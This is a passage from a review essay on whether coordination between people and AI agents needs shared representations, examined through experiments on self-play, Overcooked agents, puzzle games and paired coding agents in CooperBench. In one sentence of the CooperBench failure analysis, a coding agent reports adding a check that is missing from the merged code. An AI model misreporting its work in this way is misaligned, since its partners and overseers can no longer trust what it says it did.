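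Similarity also had a drawback when two models brainstormed together before writing stories, haiku and other short pieces, because more similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses. The quality of the writing showed no consistent trend. These results for models partly agree with Klein and colleagues' suggestion that differences in perspective can improve a human team's work.

All of this evidence is correlational. Potter and colleagues didn't alter any model's representations, and models with similar representations may be alike in other ways that help them coordinate. The researchers controlled for whether the partners were identical, came from the same family, split text into tokens in the same way or differed in size. Similarity remained the strongest predictor of cooperation, but its coefficient was only 0.06, with outcomes measured in standard deviations. They couldn't control for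 overlap in training data, which may be the most important rival explanation, because no direct measure of it exists. Models that have read the same text could have similar representations and also be good at guessing each other's words, without the first causing the second.

The link was strongest for the models' early layers. Potter and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing basic word meanings matters most. If that is right, models that learned from human writing may already share some of those meanings with people, but no people took part in these games.

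### When experimenters set the similarity

In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) themselves varied how similar a machine teacher's view of a set of items was to a human learner's. The teacher was given the items arranged on a grid, along with each item's category. It revealed the label of one item per category to the learner, who then had to label the rest. The researchers rearranged the teacher's grid so that items close together for the teacher could be far apart for the learner. They called the match between the two grids *representational alignment*.

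The 480 learners generally did better when the grids matched more closely. An error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 was about as useful as one with an alignment of 0.8 that got 40 per cent of labels wrong. Sucholutsky and colleagues calculated the effect of teachers' errors afterwards, so the evidence for this comparison is less direct than the evidence for the effect of alignment.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than the games between models, because the experimenters changed how closely the representations matched. It shows that a machine can have the right answers and still choose examples that mislead a person who arranges the same items differently. But the "representation" was an arrangement on a screen, not a concept in anyone's head. When the categories ran in columns, the benefit of very high alignment was less clear, apparently because people expected some other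 pattern. The teacher also had only one turn, and learners couldn't ask for another example. The activity camp would expect mismatched representations to do the most damage under these conditions.

Conversation seems to help people get more out of an imperfect AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher on average with an AI than alone, with gains even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. In a separate dataset where the AI only gave advice, human–AI teams gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. The two datasets differ in other ways, so conversation may not account for all of the contrast. The gains are also measured against people working alone, and someone who can do a task alone can ignore a confusing reply and answer anyway. A matcher in the tangram game can't do this, because only the director knows the target.

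People who directed GPT-5.2 in the basket study could talk as much as they liked, but their accuracy didn't rise. Talking is therefore not enough if one partner makes poor use of what the other has said. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* likewise finds signs that people adapt to the AI but current models don't yet adapt to people.

To tell whether pairs fail because of mismatched representations or poor conversation, researchers would have to measure how similarly each person and agent interpret the objects before they play. *TUX* (2026) proposes roughly this kind of score, based on how similarly a person and an agent place items under the same headings. Half the pairs could then play with free conversation and half with single messages. If low similarity predicted failure equally well in both halves, that would strongly support the view that coordination requires shared representations. If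 it predicted failure only for pairs limited to single messages, then people and AI models could see things differently and still work together, provided they could question each other and used the answers.

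## Must partners model each other's minds?

People who can't talk to each other often coordinate using *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants or intends. An AI agent might need this ability too, or it might need only the right kind of practice. Researchers have studied the question mostly with small neural networks that learn a single game from scratch, because this lets them control whom the agent practises with.

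Many of these agents learn by *self-play*, in which one program controls both players and improves by trial and error. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but it causes problems in cooperative games. Suppose two players each choose a door without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the points shown.

| | Partner chooses left | Partner chooses right |
|---|---|---|
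| Agent chooses left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent chooses right | 0 | 1 |

If the agent chooses left with probability $p$, its copy does too, so their average score is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

The score is lowest, at 0.5, when the agent has no preference. If it happens to choose left 60 per cent of the time, the score is 0.52. Leaning further left raises the score, so training pushes the agent that way until it always chooses left and scores 1. An agent that happened to lean right would end up always choosing right. Two agents that trained separately will therefore match only half the time on average. With a person who chooses left 70 per cent of the time, an agent that always chooses right will score 0.3, even though it scored 1 in training.

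Competition hides this weakness. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent, while a partner's hurts them both. In the paper's example, an agent that expects 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake, but an agent that expects 8 points with a perfect partner gets only 1 if the partner does.

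A self-play agent and its copy have identical networks, so they share as much as any two partners could. Those who think coordination requires shared representations can fairly say that this sharing is why the two succeed together and fail with others. But there are ways to make the agent a better partner without giving it anyone else's representations.

### Shuffling the labels

One of them is Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed for partners who have never practised together. It uses a game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling the game that leave the payoffs unchanged. In the door game, one can swap "left" and "right". During training, Other-Play makes this swap at random for each copy of the agent, so an agent that always chooses left meets a copy that goes right half the time. The agent's average score is then

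$$\tfrac12\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]+\tfrac12\left[2p(1-p)\right]=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is. No habit pays, and the agent has no reason to form one.

Other-Play doesn't solve the two-door game, but it helps when a third door gives a payoff of 0.9 if both players choose it. Relabelling can't swap that door with either of the others because its payoff is different. An Other-Play agent therefore learns to choose it and scores 0.9 with any other Other-Play agent. Self-play trains agents to avoid the third door, because an agent playing with a copy of itself can score 1 at one of the other doors. Hu and colleagues confirmed this in a game with ten levers, nine with a payoff of 1 and one with a payoff of 0.9.

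Other-Play agents don't model each other's minds, but each needs its partner to approach the game in the same way, and a human partner may not. Schelling's players can coordinate on "heads" because the name stands out, whereas Other-Play trains agents to ignore names.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour and number. A perfect score is 25. One group of self-play agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. In one pair, the first agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". Shuffling the colours during training raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32.

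Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. When the two games with the same deck were compared, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 cases and worse in three. This self-play agent was more robust than the ones that had averaged 2.52, and it scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of its own kind. An agent can therefore play well with agents it hasn't trained with and still be a bad partner for a person.

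### Learning from people, or from bad cooks

Most later work uses Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen fill pots with onions, wait for the soup to cook and deliver as many bowls as they can. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while their human partner filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they went round in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

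Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained an agent to cook with the imitation. Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about level with the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over ordinary self-play was statistically significant ($p=0.01$) when the researchers excluded 41 broken or uncooperative games across all agents, but not quite ($p=0.06)$ when they included them. In some of the excluded games, people had mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do.

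Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results without training the agent on recordings of people. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting points, and saved a copy of each at beginner, intermediate and expert level. A new agent then trained with all 96 copies, which no longer learned, so it had to adapt to them.

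In games with 114 people, teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with a self-play agent or an agent that had practised with an imitation of people ($p<0.001$ for each comparison). People also preferred the new agent. It needed practice with weak partners to do this well. Paired with a network that imitated people, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, but only 4.7 if its practice partners had all been experts. Leaving out the weaker partners also significantly reduced deliveries with real people.

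What an agent can learn this way is limited. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish, so every fully trained practice partner makes it. When a person decides to make tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners spoils the plan, because they differed in their routes and skill but not in their tastes. Someone has to know that people might want tomato soup before adding partners who make it.

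Practising with varied partners can still greatly improve an agent's coordination. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that people in the ring-shaped kitchen scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner. One agent that had practised with partners chosen for their different conventions beat that average, though the difference was only just significant ($p=0.045$).

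### New kitchens as well as new partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if an agent had to cope with many kitchens, because habits tied to one layout would stop working. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Its first game was much like the two doors, except that the players had to reach different squares. Agents trained by self-play on one fixed board often clashed with unfamiliar partners. Training with varied partners helped on that board, but not once the squares moved. Agents trained by self-play on many random boards scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a board they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a perfect player.

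Jha and colleagues then did the same with randomly generated kitchens and had 80 people play with these agents in two kitchens the agents had never seen. The agents scored higher with people than agents trained with varied partners did, even though those agents had practised in the same two kitchens. They scored lower than E3T, an agent that had also practised there and had learned to predict its partner's actions. But people rated the many-kitchen agents as better partners than E3T and collided with them less. Jha and colleagues suspect that stepping aside is a general habit that helps in almost any kitchen, even if it sometimes loses a few points.

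A cook can habitually step aside without modelling what the other cook is thinking, but this habit doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026) studied a game in which two players must meet at one of two places. Agents trained by self-play in many environments did well with familiar partners, but with new partners in new environments they scored only about half as much as agents trained with both varied partners and varied environments.

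The agent trained with both kinds of variety also did best with people. Seventy-three participants each played with six kinds of agent. They scored significantly higher with this one and found it more adaptable and less frustrating. E3T was not among the six, so we don't know whether it would score higher with people. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with varied partners doesn't always prepare agents for unfamiliar ones. They got better results, including with people, by blocking some of the game's states during training, which exposed agents to a wider range of imperfect partners.

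### Does practice produce a model of the partner?

Practice with varied partners might succeed because the agent learns to tell them apart, so its success doesn't necessarily mean that variety can replace theory of mind.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues looked for a model of the partner inside agents that had memory but were not instructed to predict their partners (*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, 2025). The artificial partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could choose its partner's job. After practice with many partners, the agent tended to give new ones the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths, soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

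The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the partner's speed from the agent's memory. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of a game, but improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They did much worse when the agent had practised with the same variety of partners but couldn't control their jobs, so variety alone wasn't enough, and the agent learned most about its partners when it could use the information.

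The classifiers' success doesn't prove that the agent used the information they found, because they could recover some of it even from an agent that had trained with only one partner and so had never needed to tell partners apart. The way the agent assigned jobs is better evidence that it had a working model. A stronger test would be to change the speed recorded in the agent's memory and see whether the agent gave its partner a different job.

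Zhang, Liang and colleagues found something similar, though they had trained their agent to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which depends partly on the partner. Classifiers applied to the agent's internal activity distinguished beginner from expert artificial partners, and the same classifiers loosely tracked how much *Overcooked* experience people reported. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but in the other pot if its partner was weak, so that at least one soup got cooked. Agents trained without the prediction task did worse with unfamiliar artificial partners, but the researchers didn't run that comparison with people. They say the agent captured general skill rather than a partner's specific intentions.

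### Switching theory of mind on and off

Language models allow a more direct test because a researcher can instruct one to write down what its partner is thinking. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people play a burger-making game with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Each person played with the agent's theory-of-mind module on and with it off. When it was on, the model regularly reviewed the game and wrote a short note on what the person seemed to prefer and how the agent should adjust, such as by following the person's focus on urgent orders. These notes then influenced the agent's actions and messages.

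The module had no significant effect on the team's score, but it helped people understand the agent and feel that it understood them. That feeling came more from the agent's actions than from its messages. The researchers also varied who could send messages. Teams did worst when both sides could, and most participants found messages a burden in a game where orders kept expiring.

This is evidence against the idea that explicitly modelling a partner's mind reliably improves teamwork, but it doesn't show that such modelling is useless. With the module off, the agent still used the game's history to revise its own guidelines, so it could adapt to the person without writing a theory about them. Fixed rules also handled much of its routine work, including which order to prepare first, so a written theory could change less of what it did. Both players could also see the whole kitchen, so a written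 guess about what the person was doing added little.

### People who take the AI's point of view

The human can also model the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann ask whether people who are better at taking an AI's perspective get more out of working with it. They used data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Other language models scored each person's prompts for signs that the person was considering what the AI knew and could do. Someone who describes a diagram because the AI can't see it would presumably score well.

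People with higher perspective-taking scores did better with the AI. The estimated link between these scores and solo performance was also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence that the link is stronger with AI is limited, because the estimated difference between the two links could be as small as 0.02 or as large as 1.26 on the researchers' scale. Perspective-taking had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of people's skill at working with AI that their solo ability didn't explain, which amounts to about 5 per cent of the variation in that part.

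Perspective-taking is also hard to distinguish from good prompting, because the scores come from the prompts. A person might include the right details out of habit, without thinking about what the AI knows. When Riedl and Weidmann controlled for features such as prompt length and readability, the link between perspective-taking and the quality of the AI's replies became stronger. They also found that people tended to get better replies on questions where they showed more perspective-taking than they usually did, which general experience with AI can't easily explain. But the study didn't assign people to take the AI's perspective, so it can't establish that doing so caused the better results. An experiment could teach half the participants perspective-taking and the other half to write clear, detailed prompts.

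### Predicting a partner without sharing their concepts

Modelling a partner is different from sharing a representation with it, and Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen illustrates the difference. The researchers set each partner's speed from outside, by making it wait a certain number of steps between actions, so the partner's networks didn't have to represent that speed. The agent therefore learned something useful about its partner that need not have matched anything inside the partner. Similarly, the person who describes a diagram to an AI helps only if they recognise that the two of them don't have the same information.

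This supports the activity camp, which requires partners to predict each other but not to have matching minds. The representation camp can reply that prediction sometimes requires understanding the partner's concepts. When GPT-5 described tangrams to people, for example, it would have had to predict that a person would look for a skater rather than a square above two triangles. Even then, it could have kept its own representation of the figures, just as a Dane can learn that *rolig* means "fun" in Swedish and still use it to mean "calm" in Danish.

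A detailed model of a partner can also do harm if it is wrong. Carroll and colleagues gave one agent a planner that chose its moves by predicting its partner's. The agent did well with an exact model of a simulated partner, but with an approximate model it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, partly because the planner treated the partner's most likely move as certain. An agent that has practised with many partners is less prone to this problem because it has learned to keep going when a partner does something unexpected.

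An agent probably needs to represent more of its partner's thinking the more conditions change. After the first 1,000 accounts, the shop's agent could have predicted from experience that the owner would approve a similar list. To predict the owner's reaction to the later list of 120, it would have needed to know that the owner cared about orders. The agent could have stored that as a fact about the owner while keeping its own definition, but it could not have learned it from a record of approvals alone.

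## Where does joint work with AI agents break down?

To find out how often joint work fails because agents lack knowledge about their partners, researchers have to record both failed and successful jobs and look for errors in each. They have done this for people solving puzzles with a model and for models solving puzzles together, and they have classified the failures of paired coding agents. Common-ground theory predicts that these records will contain differing assumptions that nobody checked. Action-oriented theories predict trouble mainly where partners couldn't see or correct each other's work.

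### With and without a view of the board

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise studies by Robert Kraut, Darren Gergle and their colleagues on how much people gain from seeing a partner's work. In a bicycle-repair task, pairs in the same place finished about 25 per cent faster than pairs who were apart, and adding video to an audio link didn't significantly help. In puzzle tasks, pairs who shared a view of the puzzle used fewer words and performed better. When the experimenters restricted the view, people talked more to make up for it and took longer.

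Gergle and colleagues (2013) found that a shared view helps in two ways. It shows the person giving instructions whether their partner has understood, which supports grounding, and it keeps both partners informed about the state of the task (*situation awareness*). The second benefit remained even when the partners' views were misaligned and no longer helped with grounding. This gives some support to the view that coordination requires only successful joint activity, because seeing the progress of the work helped beyond agreeing on what the words meant.

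Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people do a similar puzzle with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. A Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces and told a Worker how to build it from a set of 24, many of which looked alike. Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers, with GPT-4.1 in the other role. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more with the same four pieces in new patterns, so the partners had good reason to settle on names for the pieces.

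Pairs with the shared view completed significantly more puzzles ($p<0.001$), as both theories predict. Proponents of the activity account would point out that a Helper who sees a misplaced piece can correct it. On Clark's account, the shared view also lets the Helper see whether the Worker understood the instruction.

Common-ground theory predicts that the partners will develop shared names for the pieces and do better with practice, but accuracy didn't improve significantly in either condition, and the number of phrases that both partners used for the pieces fell. GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after "the checkerboard" would have been enough. The adaptation that did occur was one-sided. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it mentioned its software's numbers for the pieces, and some people then used them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0".

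So pairs with a view did better without building up much of a vocabulary together, which favours the position that coordination requires only successful joint activity. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because partners who settle on one name for each piece will also use fewer phrases in total, and GPT-4.1 used most of the phrases that people used. The lack of improvement doesn't refute Clark's theory either, because it predicts improvement only for partners who retain what they have established. In one pair, the person had to tell GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then tell it again when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

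The results differed most clearly from the human studies when the Helper had no view. Human pairs make up for the missing view by talking more. Pairs that included GPT-4.1 used about as many words as they did with the view, and they clarified and repaired significantly less. One person placed a piece and asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because the answers didn't help.

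This result counts against the expectation, based on Clark and Brennan, that partners will put more work into grounding when the medium gives them less evidence. It fits the activity camp's prediction that errors go uncorrected where partners can't see each other's actions. A Helper who can't see a misplaced piece doesn't know there is an error to repair, so some of the drop in repairs may be due to errors that nobody noticed. People may also try less hard with a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite Corti and Gillespie (2016), who found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

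Each combination of role and view had only ten people. No human pairs did the task, so the comparison with people relies on older experiments, some of which used speech. Newer models may also handle questions better than GPT-4.1 did.

### Feedback that agents ignored

In *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents had 400 conversations, 100 for each of four puzzles. In the first puzzle, one agent described tangrams for its partner to put in order. In the second, one agent guided its partner across a map that the partner couldn't see. In the third, the agents compared two versions of a scene, and in the fourth, they filled in a grid on which one could place only Xs and the other only Os. Each conversation ended when the pair succeeded or after 30 turns, and the pairs succeeded in 60.5 per cent of them.

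GPT-4o then read every conversation, successful or not, and listed the errors. Hernandez and Wilson grouped the 1,621 errors by similarity into six types, three of which appear below. The last two columns can be calculated from the others, given that 158 conversations failed and 242 succeeded.

| Type of error | Share of failures with it | Share of successes with it | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
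|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring feedback | 78.5% | 21.5% | 70% | 15% |
| Poor grounding | 62.7% | 42.1% | 49% | 30% |
| Poor checking of progress | 70.3% | 89.3% | 34% | 64% |

In one case of ignored feedback, an agent learned that two symbols in its answer were wrong, tried something else, and then resubmitted the rejected answer. Poor grounding covers vague or repetitive messages, such as one that mentioned "some items near the towel" when the partner needed to know which items. Poor checking was more common in successes than in failures. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs checked more often and so had more chances to check badly.

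On these figures, ignoring feedback is a much better warning sign than poor grounding. That seems to favour the activity camp, which cares most about whether partners correct mistakes. But Clark's theory also includes repair, so an agent that submits a rejected answer fails by either standard.

The obvious objection is that failed conversations contain more errors because they are longer. They ran for 30 turns, while successful ones averaged 11.1. Suppose that an error is equally likely on every turn, and that successes show how likely. The expected share of 30-turn conversations containing it is then

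$$1-(1-0.215)^{30/11.1}\approx 0.48$$

for ignored feedback and

$$1-(1-0.421)^{30/11.1}\approx 0.77$$

for poor grounding. Length alone could therefore raise ignored feedback from 21.5 to about 48 per cent, well short of the 78.5 per cent that Hernandez and Wilson found. It would raise poor grounding to about 77 per cent, which is more than the 62.7 per cent they found. So the whole difference in grounding could be due to length, but probably not the whole difference in ignored feedback.

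Two other things inflate the link between ignored feedback and failure. A pair that solves the puzzle at the first attempt is never told it is wrong, so it has no such feedback to ignore. And almost two thirds of the cases of ignored feedback came from the tangram puzzle, which only 34 per cent of pairs solved. Ignored feedback still has the strongest link with failure in Hernandez and Wilson's regression, which controls for the puzzle and the other types of error but not for length.

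Of the pairs still working at turn 12, 37 per cent eventually succeeded, compared with 19 per cent of those still working at turn 20. Hernandez and Wilson interpret the decline as a sign that early misunderstandings get worse. But success would decline even if no misunderstanding grew, because pairs with easy puzzles finish early and pairs at turn 20 have few turns left. A fairer test would count errors in the first few turns only, and then see which pairs later failed.

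GPT-4o agents sometimes gave up a correct interpretation because their partner disagreed. When this led to agreement, both partners held the same belief but had the wrong answer. People in Keysar's experiments made a different kind of error, relying too much on their own point of view.

Hernandez and Wilson also ran 200 conversations with six extra instructions in the agents' prompts. One was never to resubmit a failed answer, and another was to confirm shared understanding before going on. Success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent ($p=0.019$). It rose in all four puzzles, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in any single puzzle. Some of the failures were therefore avoidable without a better model. But the agents received all six instructions together, including general advice such as changing one thing at a time, so we can't tell whether the gain came from better grounding, better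 use of feedback or something else.

### Two coding agents and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied work closer to what people now delegate. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two features to an existing program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. Two agents each build one feature in their own copy of the program, and they can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

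| Model | Tasks passed by one agent | Tasks passed by two agents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 | 27% |

The abstract of the original version gives the average drop as 30 per cent, while the text gives a drop of around 50 per cent for the leading models. Over all five models, the number of passes fell by 46 per cent, from 1,040 to 559, so 30 per cent is too low as an average. The 50 per cent figure is rounded and covers only the three strongest models. In the version for a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%", which is correct but still understates the drop.

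The revised version also reports failures that are clear cases of miscoordination. Poor programming is harder to blame for the drop, because the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Splitting the work is not necessarily to blame either, since pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

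### What the messages achieved

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes touch the same lines and the software can't combine them automatically. Yet pairs of GPT-5 agents passed 28 per cent of tasks both with and without messages, and messaging didn't significantly improve any model's pass rate.

Those are the results after extra software had tried to resolve the conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20 per cent of tasks with messages and 14 per cent without. The messages helped, but mostly with conflicts that the software could resolve just as well.

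Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *spatial* coordination (who edits which lines) from *semantic* coordination (what the code should do). Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.5 per cent for the rest. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers. Neither habit ensures that two features will work together.

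In one task, both agents had to change a function that sorts items into groups. The first had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The second had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed in detail on which lines each would edit. The first agent mentioned that its option should be off, but the second later described the combined function with that option on. Neither agent dealt with the discrepancy, and the task failed.

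People who think coordination requires shared representations can reasonably cite this case, because the agents held different beliefs about the default and one sentence confirming it would probably have prevented the failure. But the first agent received a message that stated the wrong default as clearly as a shared screen would have shown it. The agent had the evidence it needed to correct the mismatch and didn't do so.

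To find out why pairs fail, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause.

- **Wrong expectations (42 per cent).** One agent clearly said what it was doing, but the other acted as if it weren't.
- **Broken commitments (32 per cent).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. In one case, it promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program.
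- **Poor communication (26 per cent).** For example, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 failures, so their order could easily change in another sample of 50. Also, not every type of failure fits only one theory. A wrong expectation is both a failure of interpredictability and a failure to add what the partner said to the common ground. A broken commitment breaches what Klein and colleagues call the basic compact, but it did damage partly because the partner, working on a separate copy, couldn't see that the code was missing.

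Khatua and colleagues suggest that the separate copies may also explain some of the wrong expectations. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, and an agent can't verify what its partner says about code in another copy. If so, an agent that ignores its partner's message may have understood it but given it too little weight. Letting it see the partner's code would then help more than teaching it to reason about the partner's mind.

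The 50 records were all failures, so they can't show whether any of these errors predicts failure. For example, poor checking appeared in 70 per cent of PARLEY's failures, so anyone who had read only those failures might have called it a leading cause.

### Newer models and better tools

In June 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quoted Diyi Yang, who led the CooperBench research, as saying that "today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability" when they share work. That was already out of date for at least one model, because CooperBench (2026) had published a rerun with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May. One agent working alone passed 56 per cent of tasks, and two agents that could fetch each other's code through a shared repository passed 51 per cent, a loss of less than a tenth. The rerun changed both the model and the tools, so the newer model may not account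 for all of the improvement.

Sharing code also caused a different kind of failure. In 32 per cent of pairs, both agents finished with identical code. CooperBench describes this as over-synchronising, in which the agents copy each other's work until both have the same version and one of the features is lost. Having the whole program in common did not make their joint work succeed.

A pair of agents did better than a single agent when one of the pair led. The pair shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes, and passed 61 per cent of tasks. On a subset of about 50 tasks, removing the scratchpad cut the pass rate from 62 to 33 per cent, and removing the task list cut it to 42 per cent. Both sides of the debate can cite this result, because a scratchpad makes work visible and also gives the agents the same information. The arrangement worked partly because it made the job less collaborative: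 after the other agent had finished, the lead typically spent another two minutes combining the two features by itself.

A more recent test shows that the gap hasn't closed for harder combinations. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of requests that two developers might independently give to their own agents. In some pairs, the agents have to agree on how two pieces of code will connect. In others, the obvious way of meeting one request interferes with the other, although a joint solution exists. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 86 per cent of the first kind and 62 per cent of the second. Two agents working at the same time, each unaware of the other, solved 57 and 16 per cent.

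Agents do badly when they don't know of each other. Telling each agent that it had a peer didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents generally discussed the right things, but then they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

The agents solved around half the tasks when they took turns editing the same copy of the code, and roughly a third when they worked at the same time. An agent that goes second can see what the first has done and build around it. This supports the activity camp's prediction, though the second agent can also tell from the code something of what the first was trying to do.

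Agents can see the same files and still fail to coordinate. *AgentRoom* (2026) tested coding agents in a workspace that synchronized their files as they worked. With the workspace alone, the agents would "converge on bytes but not on intent". *AgentRoom* concludes that agents also need an explicit way to coordinate, although the evidence comes mainly from a language model's ratings of the code.

### Knowing a rule and having to follow it

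Agents may abandon a design they agreed on less because they lack knowledge than because too little holds them to the agreement. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare experiment that separates these two explanations. After repeated problems, teams of agents wrote rules for themselves, such as one requiring a review of any change to how two parts of a program connect. The researchers then gave the rules to new agents that had no memory of how the rules came about.

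New teams without the rules produced correct behaviour in 25.4 per cent of tests. With the rules as text, they reached 34.6 per cent. With the same text plus software that applied the rules, for instance by assigning a reviewer or rejecting a change that lacked the required evidence, they reached 41.2 per cent. Sharing the rules as text thus added about nine percentage points, and enforcing them added another six or seven. Even with both, teams did not produce correct behaviour in more than half of the tests. Because the software enforced rules that somebody had already worked out, the experiment can't show what enforcement would achieve without shared content.

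Du and colleagues also tried their system on CooperBench, after excluding 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If they are right that these tasks are faulty, the original success rates understate what agents can do. The drop in success from one agent to two should change much less, because a task that nobody can pass lowers both rates. On 47 tasks where the same model could be compared in both settings, two agents with the new system solved 28 and a single agent solved 26. The difference is too small to show that the pair was better, but the usual penalty for working as a pair did not appear.

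### Early trouble in real conversations

Unlike puzzles and programming tests, most conversations with an AI assistant have no fixed right answer. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of such conversations and found that early failures of grounding predicted later breakdowns. Poelitz and colleagues cite their work for the finding that people and AI models differ in how often they ask for clarification.

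This is better evidence of prediction than PARLEY's totals, because the warning sign comes before the breakdown. But it doesn't favour either theory, because an early misunderstanding that neither side fixes is a failure both to establish common ground and to repair. Difficult or unusual requests could also cause trouble both early and late in a conversation, without the early trouble causing the later trouble. An experiment could test this by having the assistant ask a clarifying question at the first sign of trouble in a random half of conversations. If breakdowns became rarer in that half, it would show that early grounding itself helps prevent them.

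Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed practitioners who used language models for coding, drafting and other work. From their accounts, the researchers describe *weak collaboration*, in which a person and a model go back and forth as partners would, but the person does nearly all the repair. The person has to work out what the model misinterpreted, supply the missing assumption and redirect the work.

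Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose judging collaboration by who carries the burden of repair. A success rate can hide that burden. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, a pair would have counted as successful whether GPT-4.1 remembered a rotation or the person had to correct it every time.

### The predictions against the evidence

The table sets the theories' main predictions beside these results. Each verdict applies only to the kind of pair named.

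| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Common ground:** work fails when partners assume different things and nothing prompts them to check | Two coding agents disagreed about a default despite 3,000 words of messages. Agents in Hernandez and Wilson's puzzles failed more often after poor grounding, but length could explain this | It happens, but nobody has shown how often it is the cause |
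| **Common ground:** effort falls and accuracy rises as partners build up a history | People with GPT-4.1 became no more accurate. Human Helpers used fewer words over time, but only with a shared view | Fails for accuracy and holds partly for effort |
| **Common ground:** partners who lose sight of each other's work make up for it by talking | Human pairs did. People with GPT-4.1 talked no more and clarified less | Holds for human pairs, not for people with GPT-4.1 |
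| **Common ground:** clarification and repair go with success | People and GPT-4.1 repaired more and succeeded more with a shared view. Pairs of GPT-4o agents that ignored feedback usually failed. Messages between coding agents didn't raise success | Supported for acting on feedback, not for the amount of talk |
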